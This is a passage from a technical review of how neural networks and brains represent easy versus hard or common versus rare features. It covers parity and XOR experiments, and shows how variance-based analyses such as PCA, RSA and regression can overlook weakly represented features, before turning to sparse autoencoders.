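All 32 features were equally common, so this result is about importance. Frequency should have a similar effect, because the average loss from dropping a feature depends on its importance multiplied by how often it occurs. For rare features, doubling either one roughly doubles that loss. But frequency also changes how often features occur together and interfere with each other, so the two are not interchangeable.

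To measure how much of a dimension feature i has to itself, Bal uses

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the feature's direction, with a length that reflects its strength. A feature of length 1 at right angles to all the others has D = 1, and two such features that point in exactly opposite directions have D = 0.5 each. The measure can mislead when a feature overlaps with much stronger ones, because weakening the feature then shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction in the same proportion. A feature that the network has almost dropped can still score 1, so Bal also checks the length of W_i.

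A network with fewer dimensions than features can still represent all of them. When Bal gave 160 features equal importance and made each absent from 99% of inputs, a network with 20 dimensions represented all 160. Each feature overlapped slightly with many others, and D was about 0.08.

The model helps explain why a network might lose some features entirely, which the efficient-coding formulas do not cover. It is less suited to explaining the excess of neurons in V1, because an important feature in the model gets a stronger or less crowded direction but does not benefit from extra copies. Copies are useful in V1 because its neurons are noisy and a readout can average them.

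### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the training time or the number of units.

| Change | Efficient coding | Gradient descent | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer training | Imbalance remains | Imbalance shrinks when the task is to reproduce the input | Dropped features stay dropped |
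| More neurons or units | Proportions stay the same | Little change at the same stage of learning | Network keeps more features |

Efficient coding predicts that adding neurons doesn't change the proportion given to each feature, because the total number of neurons, N, only scales the whole distribution. If horizontal and vertical orientations are twice as common as oblique ones, they get twice the density whether the population has a hundred neurons or a million.

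Features can share dimensions because a network has seen too few examples of each one, even when it has room to represent them all separately. Bal trained a network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, about 82% of features still shared dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000.

The evidence from large vision networks is less clear. In Henderson and Serences's networks, the orientation bias generally peaked a quarter of the way through training, so some of it may fade, but it was still present at the end. Longer training is a poor test of whether the bias fades if the steps become very small. Benjamin and colleagues trained their networks for 90 passes through the images and cut the step size tenfold after every 30. Judged by step size alone, the last 60 passes were equivalent to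 just over three passes at the original step size. A better test would keep the step size constant and remove the usual penalty on large weights, because that penalty can hold back weak components however long training lasts.

In animals, the tilt illusion can follow changes in the surround up to ten times a second, which is much too fast for gradual learning to reshape the cortex each time. But slow learning could still have built the circuits that make these quick adjustments.

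In the adult cat that wore vertical goggles for a month, the share of V1 that preferred vertical ended up below normal, which is hard to explain with any of the three theories. A closed critical period could explain why the share did not grow, but not why it shrank. Repeating the experiment while tracking the same neurons would show whether they changed their preferences or stopped responding.

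## Controlled training on easy and hard features

In a network trained on ordinary photographs, a feature's simplicity is hard to separate from how often it occurs. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by designing the features themselves. They trained networks to report several statistically independent features of each input through separate outputs, with each feature relevant to only one output. This let them change one property at a time, such as how hard a feature was to compute, how common it was or when the network learned it.

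They generally trained each network until its accuracy on new examples passed 95% for every feature, and it often reached 100%. In most earlier work on simple and complex features, several features predict the same answer, so a network can answer correctly without using all of them. For example, Shah and colleagues joined a picture of a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, and a 1 to a truck. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this test, treating a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, and finds that networks generally learn the vehicle too. When several features predict the same answer, it is hard to tell whether a network has failed to learn a feature or has learned it without using it. Giving each feature its own output avoids this problem, because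 a network that outputs the hard feature correctly must have learned it.

### One input against the parity of four

In the basic experiment, the input is a list of 32 zeros and ones (an appendix gives the number as 64). The network reports two features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

Inputs A, W, X, Y and Z are relevant, and the rest are random noise that the network has to ignore. The hard feature, parity, equals 1 when an odd number of its four inputs are 1. It is hard because someone who knows three of the four inputs can still only guess the answer. In the main runs, the researchers copied the easy feature to four inputs, so that both features depended on the same number of inputs. Using a single copy made the gap between the features slightly smaller.

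The network had four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and trained for up to 500,000 passes over 4,096 examples. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The network computes each answer as a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so this final step is equally simple for both features.

The network learned the easy feature almost immediately. Even before training, a linear readout could recover it from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. Parity took much longer, but the network's outputs were eventually perfect for both features. The easy feature then explained over 50% of the variance and parity about 5%.

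The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, especially while accuracy on parity was improving fastest. Some growth is expected because the training loss rewards confident answers as well as correct ones, but the timing suggests that learning parity also strengthened the easy signal. In networks trained on four features at once, adding hard features also increased the variance explained by simpler ones, while adding simple features reduced the variance explained by harder ones.

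The two features together leave much of the variance unexplained. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their later article that a network with two outputs can use only two directions of its last hidden layer, so variation in any other direction has no effect on its answers.

### Individual units and interventions

The imbalance also appeared in individual units. In the one network that Lampinen and colleagues examined this way, most of the 64 units in the last hidden layer responded to the easy feature. Even the units that carried information about parity tended to vary more with the easy feature.

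The units that ended up with the most variance due to parity had started with the most variance due to the easy feature, so training had mostly added the parity signal to units that already had a strong easy signal. A few units had started with at least as much information about the parity inputs as about the easy one, and these became somewhat more selective for the parity inputs. The easy feature was therefore over-represented both in the number of units and in the strength of their signals. A researcher who labelled each unit by the feature that drives it most would find few parity units.

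Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network actually used the weak parity signal. For each feature, they took the activity their regression predicted when the feature was present and subtracted the activity it predicted when the feature was absent. They added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the network processed test examples. Shifting activity along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature on every example without changing its parity answers. Shifting it along the parity direction flipped the parity answers, and changed the easy ones only when the shift was extremely large.

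Parity, the weakly represented feature, may also be more vulnerable to noise. Suppose d is the difference between the average activity with and without a feature. If the feature is present in half of the examples, the activity it predicts lies d/2 to either side of the mean, and the variance it explains is ‖d‖²/4. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that d is √10, or about 3.2, times as long for one feature as for the other. A disturbance about a third as large as the one needed to reverse the other feature's answer should be enough to reverse the parity answer.

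The intervention shows that these two directions are enough to control the network's answers. It does not rule out other signals about the same features, because a strong push may override them.

### Learning order

The easy feature's advantage might have come only from being learned first. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training some networks on parity until they had mastered it, and only then adding the easy feature. At first parity explained more variance, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The easy feature still dominated at the end, though by less than when networks learned both features together. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

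*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why networks favour simple features when data are limited. It compares learning to compressing the training data into a rule plus a list of whatever the rule fails to predict. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total description only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up for the extra length. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. This may help explain why parity is harder to learn, but it doesn't explain why parity remains weakly represented in a network that has learned it perfectly.

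### Several ways to compute a nonlinear feature

Part of the remaining gap comes from the intermediate steps that a hard feature requires. Parity of two inputs, known as XOR, is the simplest example. XOR is 1 when exactly one of X and Y is 1, and a network can compute it in at least two ways:

- Method 1 checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1: AND(OR(X, Y), NOT AND(X, Y)).
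- Method 2 checks for each of the two mixed cases: OR(AND(X, NOT Y), AND(NOT X, Y)).

Suppose that two hidden units hold the intermediate results of each method.

| X, Y | Units in method 1 | Units in method 2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

With method 1, the hidden units have the same activity for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they no longer show which input was on. With method 2, they have the same activity for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each method discards information that the other keeps, so no formula can convert either pattern of activity into the other. For an easy feature, however, a linear transformation can convert any natural representation into any other.

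The table also shows why a hard feature can look weak. If the four inputs are equally common, the total variance of the two units is 3/8 with either method. The value of XOR explains only 1/8, or a third of the total, even though the network computes nothing else. The rest comes from differences between inputs that have the same XOR value.

Ordinary training produces different solutions to XOR. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden units from random starting weights and found six distinct solutions in two families. Whether two inputs produced similar activity in one family was almost unrelated to whether they did in the other.

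Lampinen and colleagues ran a second regression to count the intermediate steps in computing parity as well. They predicted activity from which of the 16 possible patterns the four parity inputs formed, rather than from parity alone. This captures any signal that depends only on those inputs. When the network had learned both features together, the easy feature still explained much more variance than all 16 patterns. When the network had learned parity first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more. The easy feature's advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come from learning order and intermediate steps together.

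This second measure probably overstates how much variance the hard feature explains. The 16 patterns already explain more variance than the easy feature before training, when the network has not yet learned to compute parity. Some of the variance they explain after training may be left over from the random starting weights. The regression can also miss some relevant activity because it does not detect units that mix the parity inputs with noise inputs.

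### How often a feature occurs

Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of prevalence by training networks on two easy features and two parity features. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but each rare feature explained less variance than the common feature of the same difficulty. They suggest that a common feature in effect gets more training updates, so the network learns it earlier.

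Some of the difference comes from how often each feature appears. A feature present in a fraction f of examples explains a variance of f(1 − f)‖d‖², where d is the feature's difference vector. That is 0.25‖d‖² for a feature present half the time and 0.09‖d‖² for one present a tenth of the time. So even if both features changed the network's activity by the same amount, the rarer one would explain only 36% as much variance. Comparing the lengths of the difference vectors would show whether the network also responds less strongly to rare features.

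Prevalence might also explain some of the apparent preference for simplicity. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, raises the possibility that networks merely favour frequent patterns, and that these tend to be simple in natural data. In the basic experiment, however, the easy feature and parity were each present half the time, and the gap between them was still large, so the frequency of the feature itself is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But each of the 16 patterns behind parity occurred in only about one example in 16, so a network that learns parity one pattern at a time still has to learn from rarer events.

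### Colour, texture and shape

Lampinen and colleagues ran similar experiments on images. Each image showed one object with one of ten colours, one of ten textures and one of ten shapes, and the network had to report all three. Colour is the simplest because a single pixel of the object reveals it, while recognising a shape requires combining information from a larger area.

They compared a plain convolutional network with a ResNet, a convolutional network with extra connections that add a layer's input to its output. They trained 32 networks of each kind on 8,192 images and measured the variance explained at the final pooling layer and the last hidden layer.

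At both the pooling layer and the last hidden layer, the plain networks favoured colour and the ResNets favoured shape. Both biases were stronger at the pooling layer. Yet both kinds of network learned colour first and shape last. In the ResNets, colour briefly explained the most variance early in training before shape overtook it. Neither ease of computation nor learning order explains why the two kinds of network favoured different features.

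The extra connections may favour features that require information from a large area. In some transformers that the researchers trained on text, the parts that process the input also have such connections, and they too tended to favour features that depended on more of the input. But adding the connections to the simple networks trained on zeros and ones did not reverse their preference for the easy feature. If the connections are responsible, their effect must depend on the kind of input or on the rest of the network's design.

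A second task used images of three objects. The network had to report the colour, texture and shape of one object, and whether the other two matched in each of these properties. A relation such as "same shape" is harder to compute than a single object's shape, because the network has to identify both shapes and then compare them. To make the answers comparable, the researchers gave every question two possible answers. They divided the ten colours into two arbitrary groups, did the same for textures and shapes, and asked only which group the object belonged to.

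At the pooling layer of both kinds of network, the properties of the single object explained more variance than the relations did. Colour and texture now explained more than shape in both, which reversed the earlier order in the ResNets. At the last hidden layer, all these differences were very small.

The second task differed from the first in several ways, so the researchers changed the ResNets' task one step at a time.

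| Task for the ResNet | Favoured at the pooling layer |
|---|---|
| One object, ten answers per property | Shape, strongly |
| One object, two answers per property | Shape, less strongly |
| One object to report and two to ignore, two answers per property | Colour and texture |
| One object to report and two to compare, two answers per property | Colour and texture |

Reducing the number of possible answers weakened the preference for shape, and adding objects that the network had to ignore reversed it. In transformers that read English sentences, the identity of a noun explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, perhaps also because the network had more possible nouns to tell apart.

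A ResNet's preference for shape over colour therefore depends on the rest of the task. The preference for basic properties over relations was more consistent, appearing in both kinds of network. But the researchers tested relations in only one type of scene, with simple synthetic objects, so this second preference may not hold for photographs.

### Network design, dropout and other exceptions

The easy feature's advantage over parity persisted under most changes to the basic network. The gap was somewhat larger in deeper networks and in networks that started with smaller weights. Layer width made little difference, and replacing the units' response function with a smoother one reduced the gap slightly.

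The main exception involved dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Without dropout, every training algorithm tested gave the easy feature a large advantage. With moderate dropout, networks trained with Adam, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, slightly favoured parity. Several other algorithms had a similar effect, but plain gradient descent still favoured the easy feature.

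The reversal appeared only at the very end of training. When accuracy on parity was between 90% and 95%, the easy feature still dominated under every algorithm. Lampinen and colleagues expect large networks to resemble this earlier stage, because developers usually stop training them before they have fully converged. Their transformer results give this some support, because the transformers favoured simpler features even with dropout and over 99% accuracy. But the researchers did not identify why Adam and dropout together reverse the preference, so it is hard to predict which other networks would do the same.

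The feature that explains the most variance can also differ between parts of a network. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about strings of nested brackets. Just before the output, the easiest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most variance. In the part of the network that reads the input, the greatest depth of nesting explained the most, although finding it requires tracking the structure of the whole string. Measuring only one layer would have given a misleading picture of the whole network.

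### Whether the imbalance is a bias

Lampinen and colleagues call these imbalances "representation biases", but in a 2025 article they raise an objection to the term. A network computes easy and hard features differently, so the resulting activity naturally differs. The differences also have real effects, such as on the size of the push needed to flip an answer. On this view, the strength of each signal accurately reflects how the network works, so it is not a bias.

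Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, but argue that the imbalance, whatever one calls it, still biases conclusions when researchers treat strong signals as the important ones.

The objection is most convincing for the part of the gap that comes from intermediate steps. In the XOR example, the feature explains a third of the variance because of how the units compute it, and calling this a bias seems wrong. The objection is less convincing for the part that comes from learning order. Networks that learned parity first and networks that learned both features together give the same answers with the same accuracy, but differ in how strongly they represent each feature. "Bias" describes this difference better because it comes from training history.

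Theiss and colleagues show mathematically that the strength of a signal can change without changing what a network computes. Their example is a hidden unit that uses ReLU, which sets its activity to zero for negative inputs. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network's outputs stay the same, but the unit's activity becomes c times as large and its variance c² times as large. We therefore can't tell from variance alone how much the unit contributes to the outputs.

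The link returns if something keeps the weights small. The total squared size of the unit's weights is

c²‖w‖² + ‖a‖²/c²

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Each term is then ‖w‖‖a‖, which measures the size of the unit's contribution to the output. If w has length 1 and a has length 9, for example, the most economical arrangement gives both a length of 3. For a given set of inputs and a given direction of w, the unit's variance is then proportional to its contribution. Theiss and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, under certain conditions.

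Many training procedures penalise large weights, so strong signals may be a better guide to importance in those networks. But the result concerns the contributions of hidden units, which often compute intermediate steps, and does not guarantee that the signal for parity will be as strong as the signal for an easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues report that the imbalances generally persist under such a penalty.

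Noise in the connections may have a similar effect. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found that a two-layer linear network can perform well on new examples, or tolerate noisy inputs, with many different patterns of internal activity. Far fewer patterns are possible if the network must tolerate random changes to its own weights, and its activity then has to reflect the task. If the same holds for the brain, where connections fluctuate, the strength of a neural signal could be more informative there than in an artificial network. This is a conjecture, since Braun and colleagues studied only artificial networks.

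## Tests of variance-based analysis and of brain-network comparison

Researchers can check whether an analysis finds every feature a system computes only if they already know what those features are. They rarely know this for a brain, but they can train a network on features they choose. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tried several common analyses on the networks they had trained to report an easy feature and a hard one, parity. The networks reported both features perfectly, so an analysis that finds only the easy one misses part of what the networks compute.

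### Principal components and plots

Researchers often simplify a network by keeping only the first few principal components of a layer's activity. Lampinen and colleagues did this to the last hidden layer of one network. With two components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than guessing on the hard feature. When they removed the top components and kept the rest, the hard feature survived better than the easy one. The share of variance kept is therefore a poor guide to which features the network can still identify.

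Plots of the first few components can also hide a feature. A plot of the network's first two components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed in each cluster. The hard feature appeared in the next components. When the researchers trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved to later and later components.

They also tried t-SNE, a plotting method designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, which depends less directly on variance. It showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was only one easy feature. With enough easy features, the hard one was again difficult to see, while the easy ones formed very clear clusters.

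A simplified network can also pass a test while lacking an important feature. Friedman and colleagues simplified transformers by keeping only the top components of the signals that control which parts of the input they combine. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of examples but not on harder ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder examples may depend on complex features with little variance, though they did not test this in these transformers.

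### Representational similarity analysis

The units of a network do not correspond one to one with the neurons of a monkey, so researchers cannot simply compare their activity unit by unit. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing distances, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*:

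1. Show both systems the same stimuli and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each system, measure how far apart the patterns are for every pair of stimuli.
3. Correlate the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that stimuli which are far apart in one system tend to be far apart in the other.

In the earlier ten-unit example, nine units copy feature A and one copies feature B. A and B can each be +1 or −1, so there are four possible stimuli, which form six pairs. Changing A alone changes nine units by 2 each, which gives a squared distance of 36. Changing B alone gives 4, and changing both gives 40. Over the six pairs, these squared distances correlate at 0.995 with those of a system that represents only A, and at −0.41 with those of a system that represents only B. By RSA, the ten units would appear nearly identical to a system that lacks B.

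The second correlation is negative partly because there are so few stimuli. If two different stimuli have the same B, they must differ in A. In a large random sample, which includes pairs of identical stimuli, the correlations are 0.994 and 0.11. A explains nine times as much variance in the activity as B, but 81 times as much variance in the squared distances, because 36 is nine times 4 and variance scales with the square. RSA on squared distances therefore exaggerates the imbalance.

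RSA can also make two systems look different when they compute the same thing. This happens with the two methods of computing XOR described earlier, because each gives the same activity to a pair of input patterns that the other represents differently. The table gives the correlations between squared distances for these two systems and a third, which copies the two inputs without computing XOR.

| Comparison | Six pairs | Large random sample |
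|---|---|---|
| Ten units with A alone | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Ten units with B alone | −0.41 | 0.11 |
| One XOR method with the other | −1 | −0.14 |
| Either XOR method with the copied inputs | 0 | 0.53 |

Each XOR system looks more like the system that copies the inputs than like the other XOR system.

Trained networks show the same pattern. Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each of many pairs of features and compared them all. Two networks that both computed parity could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. In a later article, they found that a network trained on one easy and one hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another. The ranking hardly changed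 when the researchers used cosine distance, which compares the directions of activity patterns and ignores their size.

Braun and colleagues prove that this freedom is very large in two-layer linear networks. If we multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's weights by its inverse, the outputs stay the same, but the distances between the hidden layer's activity patterns can change. They used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden activity in the shape of an elephant while the network still gave correct answers about how items fit into a hierarchy.

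### Matching distances from different features

A high RSA score doesn't guarantee that two systems use the same features either. Dujmović and colleagues took photographs that other experimenters had shown to macaques and added a small patch to each one, in a position that revealed the object's category. They put the patches in similar positions for categories that produced similar activity in the monkeys' IT cortex.

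A network trained on these images relied entirely on the patch, and its accuracy fell to about chance when the patch was absent. Yet when the test images contained patches, its RSA score with macaque IT matched that of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The score dropped when the patches were absent or when their positions did not follow the distances in IT.

The researchers designed this coincidence, so the experiment does not show how often it happens in practice. But they point out that natural categories that are similar in one way tend to be similar in others. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so a system that represents only texture could produce distances much like those of a system that represents only shape.

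### Unequal numbers of orientation-tuned neurons

RSA results also change when more neurons prefer some values of a feature than others. Bakhtiari simulated two populations of orientation-tuned neurons, one with evenly spread preferences and one in which 70% of the neurons preferred 45 degrees. The distances between orientations differed considerably between the two populations, and a plot of the second was warped towards 45 degrees.

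Bakhtiari argues that this sensitivity could be useful. A network with the cortex's excess of neurons for horizontal and vertical edges is arguably a better model of the cortex than one with units spread evenly across orientations, and it should score higher in a comparison. But an RSA score mixes this difference with many others. Measuring the orientation bias separately in the brain and the network would show whether they share it.

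### Linear regression and noise ceilings

Many studies use linear regression instead of RSA. They predict the response of each neuron, or of each point in a brain scan, from a weighted sum of a network's units, and test the predictions on new images. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes two common results: networks that perform better at their tasks tend to predict brain activity better, and early layers best predict early visual areas while later layers best predict later ones.

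Regression depends much less than RSA on how strongly the network represents each feature, because it can give a weak feature a large weight. Suppose a brain and a network represent the same two features, A and B, but the brain has nine neurons for A and one for B, while the network has one unit for A and nine for B. Ordinary regression predicts every neuron perfectly, but RSA gives a correlation of only 0.22 in a large random sample.

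*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) shows in simulations that regression and RSA respond differently to the same changes in features. Whitening, which rescales the features so that all directions have equal variance, left the regression results unchanged but could substantially alter the RSA results. Adding 40 independent features that had no effect on the simulated response lowered regression's accuracy in selecting models from 94.2% to 90.0%, but raised that of one form of RSA from 91.6% to 98.5%.

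However, regression still depends on how strongly the brain represents each feature. In the example with nine A neurons and one B neuron, a network that contains only A predicts 90% of the brain's variance, while one that contains only B predicts 10%. A network can therefore score high even if it lacks an important feature. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this could help explain why very different networks often predict brain activity about equally well. The networks may all have learned the simple or common features that dominate that activity.

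Brain recordings are also noisy, so even a perfect model would not predict them perfectly. Researchers often estimate the best possible score by measuring how well data from some people predict data from others. They call this estimate the noise ceiling and may treat a network that reaches it as having explained everything that can be explained.

The XOR systems show how comparisons based on linear regression can mislead. If two people compute XOR by different methods, with no noise, linear regression from one person's activity predicts only a third of the variance in the other's. A network that copies the two inputs without computing XOR predicts two thirds of the variance in each person's activity, twice the supposed ceiling set by the person-to-person comparison.

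Lampinen and colleagues found a similar result when they used RSA to compare trained networks. Networks trained on several easy features matched networks trained on several hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched one another. If the hard-feature networks had been human subjects, the easy-feature networks would have exceeded the noise ceiling even though they couldn't do the hard tasks.

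Nobody knows how much of the activity in visual cortex reflects representations that are incompatible between people. In language, Tuckute and colleagues found a few dimensions that people share, but most of each person's explainable variance lay outside them. Researchers could estimate the amount in vision by scanning each person repeatedly. If a person's earlier scans predict their later scans much better than other people's scans do, the usual noise ceiling counts real individual differences as noise.

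### Features in the wrong proportions

A network might contain the same features as the brain and still score badly on RSA because it represents them in different proportions. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. They compared nine networks trained on ImageNet with IT activity in brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, bodies, objects and places.

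For each layer, the researchers found the 100 principal components that accounted for most of the variation across a separate set of 3,020 photographs. They then calculated the distances between the 62 images along each component and weighted the components so that the combined distances best matched those in IT. A larger weight has the same effect as making a feature stronger or more common in the network. They chose the weights using some people and images and tested them on others.

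The trained networks explained about a fifth of the explainable variation in the IT distances without this reweighting and 48% with it, an improvement of 124%. Training the networks on ImageNet had improved the unweighted match by only about 57%. The networks had apparently learned many suitable features, but in proportions that differed from those in IT.

Reweighting also removed most of the differences between the networks. Eight of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than variation among people would explain before reweighting, and none did afterwards, although the networks ranged from 8 to 201 layers. A ranking of network designs by unweighted RSA may therefore partly reflect how strongly each design represents features shared by all of them.

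The proportions may differ because ImageNet has no category for people or faces, which matter a great deal to human vision, and because the visual cortex serves many purposes besides naming objects. The scans may also distort the proportions, since each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons. Storrs and colleagues therefore consider reweighting useful for finding out which features a network has learned. It is less suitable for testing whether training on photographs gives a network the same orientation bias as V1, because reweighting could create or remove the bias.

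One of their results supports analyses that concentrate on strong signals. Before any reweighting, keeping only the top 100 components of each layer improved the trained networks' correlation with IT by 25.5% on average. In the one network where they varied the number of components, the match had stopped improving by about 50 components. So the components with the most variance were more brain-like than the rest, at least for these images.

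But the method discards everything outside the top 100 components before the comparison, so it cannot find a weaker feature that IT also represents. Noisy scans of 62 images could also miss a feature that distinguishes only a few of them. For language, *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) found that directions chosen to predict brain activity did so with far fewer dimensions than principal components. Variance in a language model is therefore an imperfect guide to what its activity shares with the brain's, and the same could be true of vision.

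### Sparse component alignment

Regression and common forms of RSA also ignore which features individual neurons prefer. Suppose one neuron responds to faces and another to places. We could replace them with two neurons that each respond to a different mixture of faces and places without changing any of the distances between images. This kind of change, called a rotation, would not affect the score from RSA based on those distances, but an experimenter recording from single cells would notice a large difference.

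*Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) introduces sparse component alignment, a measure that does respond to rotations. The method describes each image's activity as a sum of 20 non-negative components. In the brain, many of these components respond to a recognisable category, such as faces or food. For every pair of images, the method records whether the same component responds most strongly to both. It repeats this 50 times, because the decomposition varies from run to run, and averages the results. It then correlates the averages from the brain with those from a network.

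The researchers applied it to scans of four people who had viewed thousands of photographs. They compared three pathways in the visual cortex: the ventral, which recognises objects; the lateral, which processes motion and social information; and the dorsal, which guides actions. The table gives the scores for AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Scales differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

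| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| RSA | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A network trained only to recognise objects predicts the dorsal pathway slightly better than the ventral one when the comparison uses regression. Sparse component alignment gives the same network a much higher score for the ventral pathway than for the other two pathways, where its scores are close to those of an untrained network. This result fits better with what neuroscientists know about the pathways. The other networks showed similar patterns.

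The result depends on more than the components themselves. Marvi and colleagues found only modest similarity in all three pathways when they matched the brain's components one to one with the network's. But other evidence does support paying attention to tuning. In a 2025 analysis of scans from the same dataset, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* reports that measures which preserve distances or the tuning of individual units distinguish cortical regions better than more flexible mappings do. Combining several measures worked best.

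Sparse component alignment can distinguish a face neuron from a neuron with mixed preferences, but it could still miss a hard feature whose signal is always weaker than that of an easy one. It records only the strongest component for each image, so a component that always comes second doesn't affect the comparison.

### Equalising variance

Giving every direction equal weight would avoid treating variance as a measure of importance, but it would also give too much weight to the many weak signals that are unimportant. In the last hidden layer of the network trained on parity, up to 62 irrelevant directions could count as much as the two that affect the answers. In a brain recording, equal weights would also amplify measurement noise.

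Separating the features before testing for them may work better. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, split a table of similarities between stimuli into a small number of dimensions. Researchers can then test for animacy by comparing it with the one dimension that fits it best, instead of with similarities that also depend on size, shape and other features.

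In simulations, ordinary RSA rarely detected dimensions that contributed little variance, while the new method often did. The new method also detected features at higher noise levels than RSA, even when all the features were equally strong. However, it was less accurate when the dimensions overlapped heavily, and a feature like parity could be hard to recover if a network spreads it over several intermediate steps.

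### Causal tests

A network that computes an easy and a hard feature shares a computation with a network that computes only the easy one. RSA correctly measures them as similar, but it would be a mistake to infer that they share all their computations. Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude from this that comparing representations is useless.

Causal tests can show which signals a system uses. Sexton and Love, for example, replaced part of a network's activity with activity predicted from brain recordings and checked whether the network still worked. This tests whether the brain signals contain what the network needs. Testing whether the network captures everything the brain needs would require replacing activity in the brain.

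Experimenters also tend to use PCA, regression or similar methods to choose what to manipulate, so they are unlikely to test a feature that these methods miss. A strong manipulation can also hide the effects of weaker signals, as with the interventions on parity described earlier.

A researcher can reduce this risk by starting from behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues recommend listing everything a system can do and checking which signals account for each ability. In their simple network, this would quickly reveal the problem, because the strongest components cannot explain the correct answers about parity. Listing all of an animal's abilities is much harder.

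### Encrypted computation and hard tasks

In the extreme case, a system can use a feature that no simple analysis of its activity would find. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result, and decrypting it gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the unencrypted data. The computer therefore works systematically with information that no one can read without the key.

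Brains and trained networks are unlikely to work this way. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and a system that has to act quickly probably benefits from representations that later stages can read easily. The example shows only that a system can compute something useful without its activity being easy to read.

Yamins and Nayebi go further and argue that hard tasks force networks to use similar representations. They prove that if two networks have no units to spare, solve a sufficiently hard task and match linearly in two successive layers, then their individual units must match in the earlier layer. They also prove that, under similar conditions, networks that match linearly in the final layer also match linearly in the earlier layers. They conclude that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks.

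These results give a reason to expect brains and networks to share features if both nearly meet the conditions. But they place few limits on over-representation. In the proof, identical units count only once, and in networks with ReLU units, two units can match even if their responses differ in size. Two systems would therefore still match if one had nine copies of a unit and the other had one, or if a unit's response were three times as large in one as in the other.

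## Tests of sparse autoencoders

When researchers compare whole patterns of activity, a strong feature can hide a weak one. Listing a network's features separately would avoid this problem, and sparse autoencoders are the most widely used attempt to do so. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and describes each pattern of activity as the sum of a few of them. In principle, weak and strong features can then each have their own dictionary entry, called a latent. The dictionary usually has several times as many latents as the layer has units, because a network in superposition represents more features than it has units.

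### The loss

Let x be the activity of a layer, with one number for each unit. The autoencoder calculates

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b)), then x̂ = W_d z + b

Here z holds the activities of the latents, most of which are zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts W_e, W_d and b to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

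‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. The directions usually have length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activities smaller and the directions longer. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives essentially this loss in a study of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions.

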